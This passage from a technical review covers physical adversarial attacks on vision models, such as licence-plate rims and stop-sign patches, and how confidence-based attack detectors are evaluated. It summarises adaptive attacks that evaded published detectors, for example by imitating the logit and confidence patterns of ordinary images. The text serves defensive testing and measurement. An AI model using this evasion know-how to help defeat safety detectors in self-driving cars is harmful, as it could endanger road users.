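The disruption rim's effect on confidence varied widely with lighting. Over all lighting conditions, it lowered mean confidence by 20.5% on the model it was made for and by 14.2% on a larger version. In full sun, the reductions were 31.2% and 22.0%. At night with a camera flash, confidence was higher than for the clean plate, and correct reads went up by 35%. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think that the rim helped the model locate the plate, because their objective also rewarded drawing the box around the whole rim, and that the plate reflected enough of the flash to be easy to read.

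An attack detector that pooled all lighting conditions would average a large drop with a rise, and so understate the effect in sunlight. Missing the rim under flash would do little harm because the attack failed there.

The impersonation rim also barely changed the usual relationship between confidence and distance. Kalidasu and Ganapathy measured this relationship with distance correlation, which ranges from 0 (no relationship) to 1. It was 0.53 for the clean plate. They report that the disruption rim reduced it by 0.108 and the impersonation rim by only 0.010. These reductions don't match the separate values they list, so the figures are rough at best.

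### Which attacks have to change the score

A hiding attack must lower the confidence scores to work. An attack detector that takes account of frames where the sign goes undetected can catch it, except when signs often go undetected without an attack, such as in fog or behind parked vehicles.

An attack that produces a wrong label has more freedom, because the wrong label can win with a score of 0.5 or 0.99. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) explains why standard attacks still tend to stand out. Some look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, which leaves the image unusually close to the boundary between two classes. Others push the wrong label's score as high as possible, which makes the classifier unusually confident. Both traces come from the attacker's objective, so an adaptive attack can aim for the confidence of an ordinary image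 instead.

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) also concludes that this limits attack detectors based on softmax scores. Its system measures how predictions and internal features change when the image is altered, but the paper still lists adaptive attacks and physical conditions among the remaining risks.

### What happened when researchers attacked the attack detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors on digital attacks against MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They first used a strong standard attack that was not designed to evade the detectors, and six of the ten did much worse than expected. One of the six, a neural network that had caught 99% of simpler attacks, caught 81% of the stronger ones, with a false-alarm rate of 28%.

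They then designed an attack for each of the ten methods. Five methods added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Two of the ten methods compared distributions, and neither worked on CIFAR-10, even against an attacker who wasn't trying to evade it. A test based on maximum mean discrepancy found no difference between clean and attacked images, even with 10,000 images. Gao and colleagues later fixed several problems with that kind of test, so this result doesn't settle whether such tests can work. The other method estimated how typical an image's internal features were for its predicted class. By that measure, the attacked image was more typical than the original in 80% of cases.

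The detection method that was hardest to evade switched off random parts of the network and measured how much the output varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because the method still detected 60% of the attacked images. A second attack with a better objective succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, it needed changes about five times as large as those needed to attack the unprotected network, but they were still too faint to see. One failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a method is secure.

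The log-odds test from Roth and colleagues, which checks how noise shifts the logits, also failed. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10, in a setting where its reported detection rate was 71.4%. They reduced that rate to 0% by making the logits of attacked images resemble those of ordinary images, both with and without noise.

In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) independently broke the same test. Their attack reduced its detection rate to at most 2.2% at a 5% false-alarm rate. Training a new detector on examples of their attack raised the detection rate to 62.7%, but a further adaptive attack cut it to 1.7%. After they repeated the cycle of attack and retraining, the detection rate was still only 2.9%.

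These detection rates are lower than the false-alarm rates, so the attacked images looked more normal than genuine ones. This makes sense for the attack by Hosseini and colleagues because it aimed for the average logits of each class, and genuine images vary around that average.

A test on a whole batch might detect scores that are too close to average. Suppose genuine scores have a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and attacked scores have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.005. A threshold of 0.871 would flag almost none of the attacked frames, but the KS statistic would be about 0.35, which is significant with roughly 31 independent frames per recording. To evade this test, the attacker would have to imitate the spread as well. Both groups broke a test applied to one image at a time, so their results don't show how well a batch test would work.

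Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, and nearly all of the papers proposing those defences had already included adaptive attacks. They add that their attack on the log-odds test would probably work less well against a classifier trained on attacked images, because it is harder to make one image produce another class's logits on such a classifier.

### Patch defences under adaptive attack

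Most of the methods above were tested on faint changes spread over a whole image. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial patch defences, most of which try to find the patch and remove it from the image. They conclude that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, though some defences held up much better than others.

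SAC, which uses a segmentation model to locate the patch, was easy to bypass. PAD stayed relatively robust. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimising an attack against its large, complex segmentation model. A defence that relies on detecting sharp changes between neighbouring pixels failed against smoother patches.

Two other defenses, Zmask and Jedi, look for properties that a patch seems to need. Zmask looks for unusually strong activations inside the network, and Jedi looks for image regions with high entropy. An attacker can suppress either property, but the patch then becomes less effective.

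A patch that hides an object has to lower the object's confidence score, so it can't succeed while the score stays normal. An attack that causes a wrong label can, because a wrong label can come with almost any score.

A defence that relies on a property attackers find hard to suppress won't necessarily work well against ordinary attacks. Across 11 object detectors, patches designed to hide people reduced the average precision for detecting them to 30.7%. Zmask raised it to 56.7% and Jedi to 58.9%. NutNet raised it to 76.5%, although it was more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than another defence of its type.

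Zheng and colleagues also filmed printed patches, but they report that test separately from the adaptive attacks. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) comes closer to a physical test of this kind, reporting that one set of printed clothes defeated several patch defences both on camera and digitally. None of those defences tested confidence distributions.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

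*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that the difference in difficulty between detecting an attack and correctly classifying the attacked image is smaller than it seems. Detection sounds easier because the detector only has to raise an alarm.

Take a classifier with an attack detector attached, and call the pair robust at distance ε if it does two things. It must label the clean image x correctly without an alarm. For every altered image within distance ε of x, it must either raise an alarm or give the correct label. Tramèr uses this pair to build a classifier that never raises an alarm and is robust at distance ε/2:

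1. Run the pair on the image x̂, which an attacker may have moved up to ε/2 away from x.
2. If there is no alarm, output the label.
3. If there is an alarm, search every image within ε/2 of x̂ for one that raises no alarm, and output its label.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and raises no alarm. Whatever image x′ it finds has the right label, because of the triangle inequality:

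d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The classifier and detector together are robust up to ε, so the classifier must correctly label any image in that range that doesn't set off an alarm. The proof also works in reverse, so a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be used to build an attack detector that is robust at ε.

Step 3 is impractical because searching all those images would take far too much computation, so the theorem doesn't provide a useful classifier. It also doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible. It is evidence that robust detection is hard only if robust classification would stay hard with unlimited computation. Tramèr thinks it probably would, since the evidence suggests that a shortage of training data is the main limit, and the construction needs no extra data.

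Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether published results are plausible. A conservative estimate of the robust accuracy that a result implies is

1 − (false-alarm rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error rate)

For an attack detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021, this is 1 − (0.20 + 0.19 + 0.05) = 0.56. This would imply a classifier with 56% accuracy at half the distance, where the best known classifier managed 10%. Of 14 published methods, 12 implied classifiers much more accurate than the best available at the time. Most of the methods had been tested only on fixed attacks, so their reported detection rates were probably too optimistic.

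The log-odds test was one of the two that passed this check. It implied an accuracy of at least 66%, below the 79% that existing classifiers had reached. Adaptive attacks still broke it, so passing the check does not show that a method works.

The proof doesn't cover adversarial patches. It requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of a patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it changes, doesn't. For example, two small patches in opposite corners of a picture don't add up to one patch of twice the size. For stickers and printed rims, the theorem therefore gives reason for suspicion but doesn't establish a limit.

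### What a physical attacker has to match

Physical attacks are arguably harder to disguise than digital ones. In most of the digital tests above, the attacker could change each image separately and knew exactly what the model would receive. A physical attacker prints one object and leaves it in place. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that the pattern has to survive printing, the camera, sensor noise and changes in viewpoint, distance and light.

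Against an attack detector with matched baselines, the same pattern would also have to satisfy, for every environmental condition e that the attack detector checks,

D(Fₑ, Gₑ) < dₑ

where Fₑ is the baseline distribution, Gₑ is the distribution of scores for the attacked object, D is a measure such as the KS statistic and dₑ is the threshold. Matching the average over all conditions isn't enough. The two attacked signs in the RP2 lab test, for example, had nearly equal scores from one position and very different ones from another.

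Results with the licence-plate rims suggest that lighting is particularly hard to plan for. Kalidasu and Ganapathy included random darkening in their optimisation, but the disruption rim lowered confidence in sunlight and raised it under flash.

How hard it is for an attack to keep confidence scores looking normal depends on the baseline, meaning the scores the model gives unaltered objects. If those scores are near 1 from every side, as Faster R-CNN's were for a person in daylight, a false object needs equally high scores to look normal, which is roughly what standard attacks already aim for. A baseline with a distinctive pattern over distance and angle would be harder to copy. An attacker can often choose a foggy night, when even a baseline for the same conditions has to tolerate larger differences. The attack may also need to work for only part of the approach to the object.

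Attacks are also getting easier to build. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated and need careful tuning for each defence. Kalidasu and Ganapathy had commercial coding assistants write all the code for their rims and spent less than $100, excluding the evaluation. Their attack wasn't adaptive, but relying on a shortage of skilled attackers would be unwise.

Nobody appears to have measured how much less often a physical attack succeeds when it must also keep the confidence distribution normal. No published study seems to have tested a confidence-distribution method against a printed object designed to evade it. *AdvScene* could be a starting point, because it follows one fixed patch through controlled changes of view in a reconstruction of a real scene.

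### USAD under adaptive attack

The nearest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who designed adaptive attacks on USAD, their test for batches of images. The attacks tried to fool the classifier and, at the same time, to reduce the statistic that the test measures. They were digital attacks on CIFAR-10 images, with changes of at most 4 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel. These are the detection rates at a 5% significance level:

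| Images in the batch | Spread alone | Stability alone | USAD, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, ordinary attack | 100% | 48.6% | 100% |
| 10, adaptive attack | 18.6% | 38.8% | 81.8% |
| 20, adaptive attack | 32.6% | 71.4% | 99.8% |
| 30, adaptive attack | 41.6% | 76.8% | 100% |
| 50, adaptive attack | 61.4% | 91.4% | 100% |

The spread statistic lost most of its power once the attacker targeted it, while the stability statistic lost much less. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can hide the unusual spread fairly easily, but that making the images more stable under noise tends to weaken the attack.

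Larger batches restored much of the lost power, which isn't possible when each image is tested alone. Combining the statistics also helped a great deal here, although it had lowered the detection rate when only a few images in a batch were attacked. This is a reason to test several properties of the confidence score distribution together, since an attacker who matches the mean may still get the spread wrong.

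USAD's results may overstate how well it works, because its inventors designed the adaptive attacks used to test it, and Tramèr and colleagues found that such tests are often too weak. It also uses features from inside the classifier, which contain far more information than a single confidence score. Physical attacks could be harder or easier than Zhou and colleagues' digital ones. Their attacker could adjust every image in the batch separately, which a printed sign doesn't allow, but could change each pixel only slightly, while a sticker can be any colour the printer can produce.

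## Setting the threshold and testing the attack detector

The right threshold for an attack detector depends on how rare attacks are. On AdvNet, where 60% of the photographs show attacked signs, VisionGuard detected 80% of the attacks on LISA-CNN and raised false alarms on 19% of the unattacked signs. Attacks are much rarer on real roads, so nearly every alarm there would be false at the same rates.

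### How many alarms are real?

Suppose attackers have altered one sign in 100,000. This figure is only an assumption, but attacked signs are surely rare. Among 10 million signs, 100 would be attacked and 9,999,900 clean. VisionGuard would flag 80 of the attacked signs and 1,899,981 of the clean ones, so the share of real alarms would be

80 / (80 + 1,899,981) = 1 / 23,751

or about one in 24,000. On AdvNet, the same rates make 86% of the alarms real.

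If b is the share of signs that are attacked, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = d × b / [ d × b + f × (1 − b) ]

Half the alarms are real when f = d × b / (1 − b), where f is the false-alarm rate, d is the fraction of attacks detected, and b is the fraction of signs that are attacked. With d = 0.80 and b = 0.00001, f is 0.0008%, or one false alarm per 125,000 clean signs. Even if the detector caught every attack, the false-alarm rate could be no higher than 0.001% for half the alarms to be real. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that detects computer break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate limits its performance.

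A common way to choose a threshold is to take the point on the ROC curve closest to the top-left corner, where the detection rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is 0%. This rule gives the rates of missed attacks and false alarms equal weight, which makes little sense when clean signs outnumber attacked ones by 100,000 to one. Kaur and colleagues set the Mahalanobis method to a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 8%. That point is further from the corner than VisionGuard's but gives a slightly higher share of real alarms, about one in 16,000 at that ratio.

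It is more sensible to decide how many false alarms are tolerable and then choose the threshold that detects the most attacks within that limit. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, similarly recommend looking at the ROC curve only up to a manageable false-alarm rate.

### Responding to an alarm

If one alarm in 24,000 is real, braking hard at every alarm makes sense only if missing an attack does at least 24,000 times as much harm as braking needlessly. A fatal crash might do that much harm, but needless hard braking can also cause crashes, and this car would brake at almost one clean sign in five.

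The car could instead check more frames. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by d / f, which is 0.80 / 0.19 = 4.2 for VisionGuard. Eight independent alarms would multiply the odds by about 99,000, making an attack about as likely as not. But consecutive frames aren't independent, so eight alarms in a row are much weaker evidence.

Another source of information, such as a map of known signs, would help more because its errors have different causes. If it confirmed 90% of real attacks but only one false alarm in 1,000, about one confirmed alarm in 27 would be real. That could justify slowing gently, but probably not an emergency stop.

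The best response to a single unconfirmed alarm is probably to log it so that someone can inspect the sign later, especially if several cars flag it on different days. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the system useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond. A car can't wait as long, because the distance it has left to stop in keeps shrinking.

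### Holding out whole signs, conditions and cameras

A fair test needs separate data for recording the baseline, setting the threshold and measuring the final result. Randomly splitting a video's frames doesn't keep the data separate, because near-copies of the same frame end up in every part.

Stallkamp et al. (2011) built the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) from sequences of images taken while driving past signs, with 30 images per sign in the final set. If a tester randomly assigned 80% of the images to training, practically every test image would show a physical sign that also appears in the training set. The tester should instead keep all 30 images of a sign in the same set.

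All frames from the same environmental condition also need to stay together, either in the data used to set the threshold or in the test data. Setting a threshold on sunny frames and testing it on other sunny frames doesn't show how it performs in fog, where the earlier worked example had a false-alarm rate of 63%. The test should also include a camera that the tester didn't use to set the threshold, since exposure and image processing affect the scores. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) applies part of this idea to digital patches by adding three kinds of image noise only to the test images.

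Clean and attacked recordings must also match in everything except the attack. In a malware detection example from Arp and colleagues, a classifier found 96.4% of the malware when the harmless apps came from Google Play and the malicious ones from Chinese app shops, but only 84.6% when all the apps came from Google Play. One of its most useful clues was the web address of Google Play, so it had partly learned to recognise the shop. An attack detector could have the same problem if the tester filmed all the clean signs in the morning and all the attacked ones in the afternoon.

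These problems are common. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls they had identified. Data snooping, which includes using test data before the final evaluation, was at least partly present in 73% of the papers.

### Clean signs, blank patches and dirt

Every attacked recording needs a clean one at the same distance. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed printed stop signs on a real road from 45 metres down to 4 metres, with at least 400 frames in each distance range. YOLOv2 detected the clean sign and the RP2 sign in these shares of frames:

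| Distance | Clean sign | RP2 sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over their nine distance ranges, YOLOv2 missed the RP2 sign 71.2% of the time, which they report as the attack success rate. By the same calculation, it missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time. Most of the apparent success was therefore due to YOLOv2's failure to detect distant signs.

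The test should also include signs with blank patches, mud, snow and ordinary stickers, with a separate false-alarm rate for each. Suppose an attack detector flags 5% of bare signs and 60% of signs with ordinary stickers. If one in ten unattacked signs has a sticker and the rest are bare, the overall false-alarm rate is 10.5%, compared with 5% in a test on bare signs alone, and more than half the false alarms come from stickers.

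### Missed detections and misplaced boxes

As well as counting frames without a detection, the tester should check where each box is. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, separate three ways in which a patch can make a model fail to locate a person:

- omission: the model outputs no box
- substitution: the box is on the patch
- displacement: the box is on neither the person nor the patch

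An attack detector that uses the highest "person" score anywhere in the image could classify a substitution or a displacement as a normal detection. Both failures are common on some models. On street photographs from Waymo, a self-driving car company, patches made the object detector GDINO-Tiny fail in 62.1% of cases. Displacements occurred in 36.7% of all cases, substitutions in 16.6% and omissions in only 8.8%.

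### False alarms per kilometre

A false-alarm rate per frame is hard to relate to driving, so a test should also report false alarms per kilometre or per hour. Several alarms during one approach to a sign should count as one event. On a road with five clean signs per kilometre, a false-alarm rate of 19% per sign means about one false alarm per kilometre. At 0.0008%, there would be one every 25,000 kilometres.

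The tester should give these figures for each condition as well as overall. If the false-alarm rate is 5% in clear weather and 63% in fog, and 5% of the test is foggy, the overall rate is 7.9%. A reader who sees only the overall rate can't tell that the attack detector is useless in fog.

Confirming a very low false-alarm rate also requires a very large test. If n independent trials produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.0008%, a tester would need about 375,000 clean approaches without a false alarm. At five signs per kilometre, that is 75,000 kilometres of driving. AdvNet has 2,645 clean photographs, so even zero false alarms on it would only show that the rate is below about 0.11%, assuming the photographs were independent.

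Ordinary driving footage is the obvious source for so many clean approaches. It might contain an attacked sign, but a person could inspect the few approaches that set off an alarm.

### An attacker who knows the threshold

The final test should include an attacker who knows the model, the baseline distributions and the threshold. Arp and colleagues consider this kind of evaluation mandatory in security research, and it is needed because adaptive attacks have defeated earlier methods.

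The most useful result is the share of attempts in which the printed object fools the vision model without setting off an alarm. The detection rate alone can make the attack detector look worse or better than it is. An attacker might avoid every alarm by making a pattern so weak that the model still reads the sign correctly, which gives a detection rate of 0% even though the attack failed. A detector that flags 90% of attacks doesn't help if the 10% it misses are the only ones that fool the model.

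### Detecting the attack in time to stop

An alarm is much less useful once the car has passed the point where it needed to brake. Driving Theory 4 All's *Learning to drive* gives the UK Highway Code's stopping distance at 30 mph as 23 metres, with 9 metres for thinking and 14 for braking. According to the road safety charity Brake, the thinking distance assumes a reaction time of 0.67 seconds, but the average is 1.5 seconds, which adds 11 metres.

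At 30 mph, a car covers 13.4 metres per second. If the camera can first read a sign at 45 metres, this is the time available for checking it:

| Who responds | Stopping distance | Time left for checking | Frames at 30 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking with no delay | 14 m | 2.3 s | 69 |
| Driver reacting in 0.67 s | 23 m | 1.6 s | 49 |
| Driver reacting in 1.5 s | 34 m | 0.8 s | 25 |

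The VisionGuard videos don't test this, because the camera moved at roughly walking pace, taking about 12 seconds to cover the last 15 metres. A car at 30 mph would cover that distance in 1.1 seconds, giving 34 frames instead of about 360. By the time a vote over 30 frames finished, the car would almost have reached the sign.

YOLOv2 missed the RP2 sign more often than the clean one only within 10 metres, and a car at 30 mph can't stop in that distance. An attack detector that relied on missed detections would therefore raise the alarm too late. The confidence scores for the two signs might have differed at longer distances, but the table gives only detection rates.

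A late failure may also do less harm than it seems. In Wang and colleagues' 2023 simulations, a car with a tracking system drove towards stop signs at 25, 30 and 35 mph. In ten runs at each speed, none of the five combinations of attack and object detector made the car cross the stop line, because it always registered the sign before it needed to brake. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the distances that matter for braking, the violation rate rose by around 70%. A good test should therefore include attacks that work at those distances.

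The test should also measure what the car does. *SoK* (2022), a survey of AI security in self-driving cars, uses the share of runs in which the car stops, the share in which it crosses the stop line, and how far over it goes. Comparing these measures with the attack detector on and off would show whether its alarms help. The test also needs runs with clean signs, since an attack detector that makes the car brake constantly might prevent every violation.

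### APRICOT: printed patches in public places

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) published *APRICOT*, a set of 1,011 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. They made 60 patches, designed to make an object detector report something that isn't there, such as an apple or a person. Twenty volunteers photographed them with mobile phones, indoors and outdoors, from various distances and angles. Each patch appears in 10 to 42 photographs.

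The patches worked much less well when photographed than when pasted into images digitally. Faster R-CNN reported a false object at the patch in 38% of the photographs, compared with 77% of the digital images. It reported the attacker's chosen object in 11% of the photographs and 24% of the digital images.

Braunegg and colleagues found that detections caused by patches and other detections had similar distributions of confidence scores, which suggests that a single threshold on the score would not work. Their comparison mixed many objects, places and distances, so a baseline matched on those conditions could still work.

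They also tested several ways to flag the patches. They applied two of these to the 4,428 Faster R-CNN detections with scores above 0.3, of which 273 came from patches. Both adapt methods that Carlini and Wagner had re-tested on digital attacks. The density method flags detections whose internal features are unusual for their class, and the Bayesian uncertainty method flags those whose predicted class varies a lot when parts of the network are switched off at random.

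Both methods were effective according to their ROC curves, but combining them was only slightly better than using uncertainty alone. Braunegg and colleagues caution that the methods may partly be detecting the model's ordinary mistakes rather than attacks, because an unusual object or a wrong label can also come with high uncertainty.

The reconstruction method does not use the object detector. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, on small squares of normal photographs, then flags squares that the network rebuilds badly. This separated adversarial patches from their surroundings fairly well, but leaves caused false alarms because their fine texture is hard to rebuild. A density test on the autoencoder's compressed features worked poorly.

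Braunegg and colleagues also trained a model to find patches directly, using images with patches pasted in digitally. Its average precision on the printed patches was 0.943. A version trained on patches of random noise reached 0.936, so the first model may mostly have learned to find bright, textured shapes. Its most confident mistakes were mainly on colourful, textured objects, which is another reason to include harmless posters and stickers in a test.

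APRICOT is valuable because its patches are real and its settings varied, but it has no photographs of the same scenes without the patch and no long series of frames taken under fixed conditions. So a tester can't use it to measure how much a patch changes the distribution of confidence scores for one object.

### The 2025 benchmark of patch defences

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues is much larger, with 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 object detectors. Its 94,000 images contain 94 types of patch, all added digitally. The main measure is the detectors' average precision in detecting people after a defence has processed the image.

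How accurately a defence located patches poorly predicted how well it worked. NutNet restored detection best, even though NAPGuard was the best at locating patches. The defences also struggled with patches that resemble natural pictures. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to those patches' different data distribution rather than their fine detail, which was similar to that of other patches. Retraining existing defences on the new images raised average precision by a mean of 15.09 points.

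NutNet took 71 milliseconds per image, in which time a car at 30 mph travels about one metre. PAD was nearly as effective but took about 32 seconds, in which time the car would travel some 430 metres.

Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches at three distances, five light levels and various angles. PAD fell behind many of the other defences in this test because it often mistook people for patches. The test has 540 frames, an average of 18 per patch across all these conditions. That is enough to compare defences roughly, but too few to estimate the distribution of confidence scores for one patch in one condition.

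The digital images can be compared with and without a patch because the original photographs are available. However, each photograph shows a scene at one moment, so the scores vary mostly because the people and backgrounds differ. Average precision also doesn't show how often an attack detector would raise a false alarm.

### Attack success depends on the confidence cut-off

Liang and colleagues' October 2026 evaluation compares six object detectors with five vision-language models, which take an image and a written request and can reply with the coordinates of a box. As a control, it first puts a plain grey patch on each image. It then counts attacks only on images where the model still finds the person:

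conditional attack success = images where the adversarial patch causes a failure / images where the model succeeds with the grey patch

This rate changes greatly with the confidence score that a box needs to count as a detection:

| Object detector | Lowest cut-off | Attack success | Highest cut-off | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.1 | 67.2% | 0.7 | 83.8% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 0.1 | 34.7% | 0.7 | 68.6% |
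| GDINO-Tiny | 0.1 | 4.5% | 0.4 | 81.2% |
| GDINO-Base | 0.1 | 3.6% | 0.4 | 77.4% |

GDINO-Tiny looks almost immune to the patch at a cut-off of 0.1 and very vulnerable at 0.4. In most images, the patch evidently left a correct box but lowered its score to between 0.1 and 0.4. This is a strong reason to save boxes that score below the reporting threshold.

At GDINO-Tiny's usual cut-off of 0.3, the attack succeeded in 63.6% of the selected images. The selection included only images in which the model found the person when the patch was grey. If we count a missing correct box as a score of zero, the KS statistic between the grey-patch and adversarial-patch scores on these images must therefore be at least 0.636. This overstates the gap for ordinary footage, which also includes images in which the grey patch produces a low score.

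Liang and colleagues point out that the vision-language models return a box without a confidence score. An attack detector would need access to the probabilities inside the model or another signal, such as how the box moves between frames.

This evaluation uses only digital patches and includes each photograph once, so the results can't show how scores vary while a camera films the same person. The vase experiment comes closer to measuring this variation, but it uses only one object and has no repeated clean recordings.

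A useful dataset would extend that design to many objects. Twenty signs in ten conditions, each filmed bare, with a blank patch, with an ordinary sticker and with an adversarial patch, would make 800 combinations. Five separate ten-second recordings of each would make 4,000 recordings, or about 11 hours of video. The dataset should include the scores of all boxes, even those below the reporting threshold. It would be large enough to compare methods across signs and conditions. However, only 3,000 of the recordings would have no adversarial patch, so even zero false alarms on them would only show that the false alarm rate was below about 0.1%.
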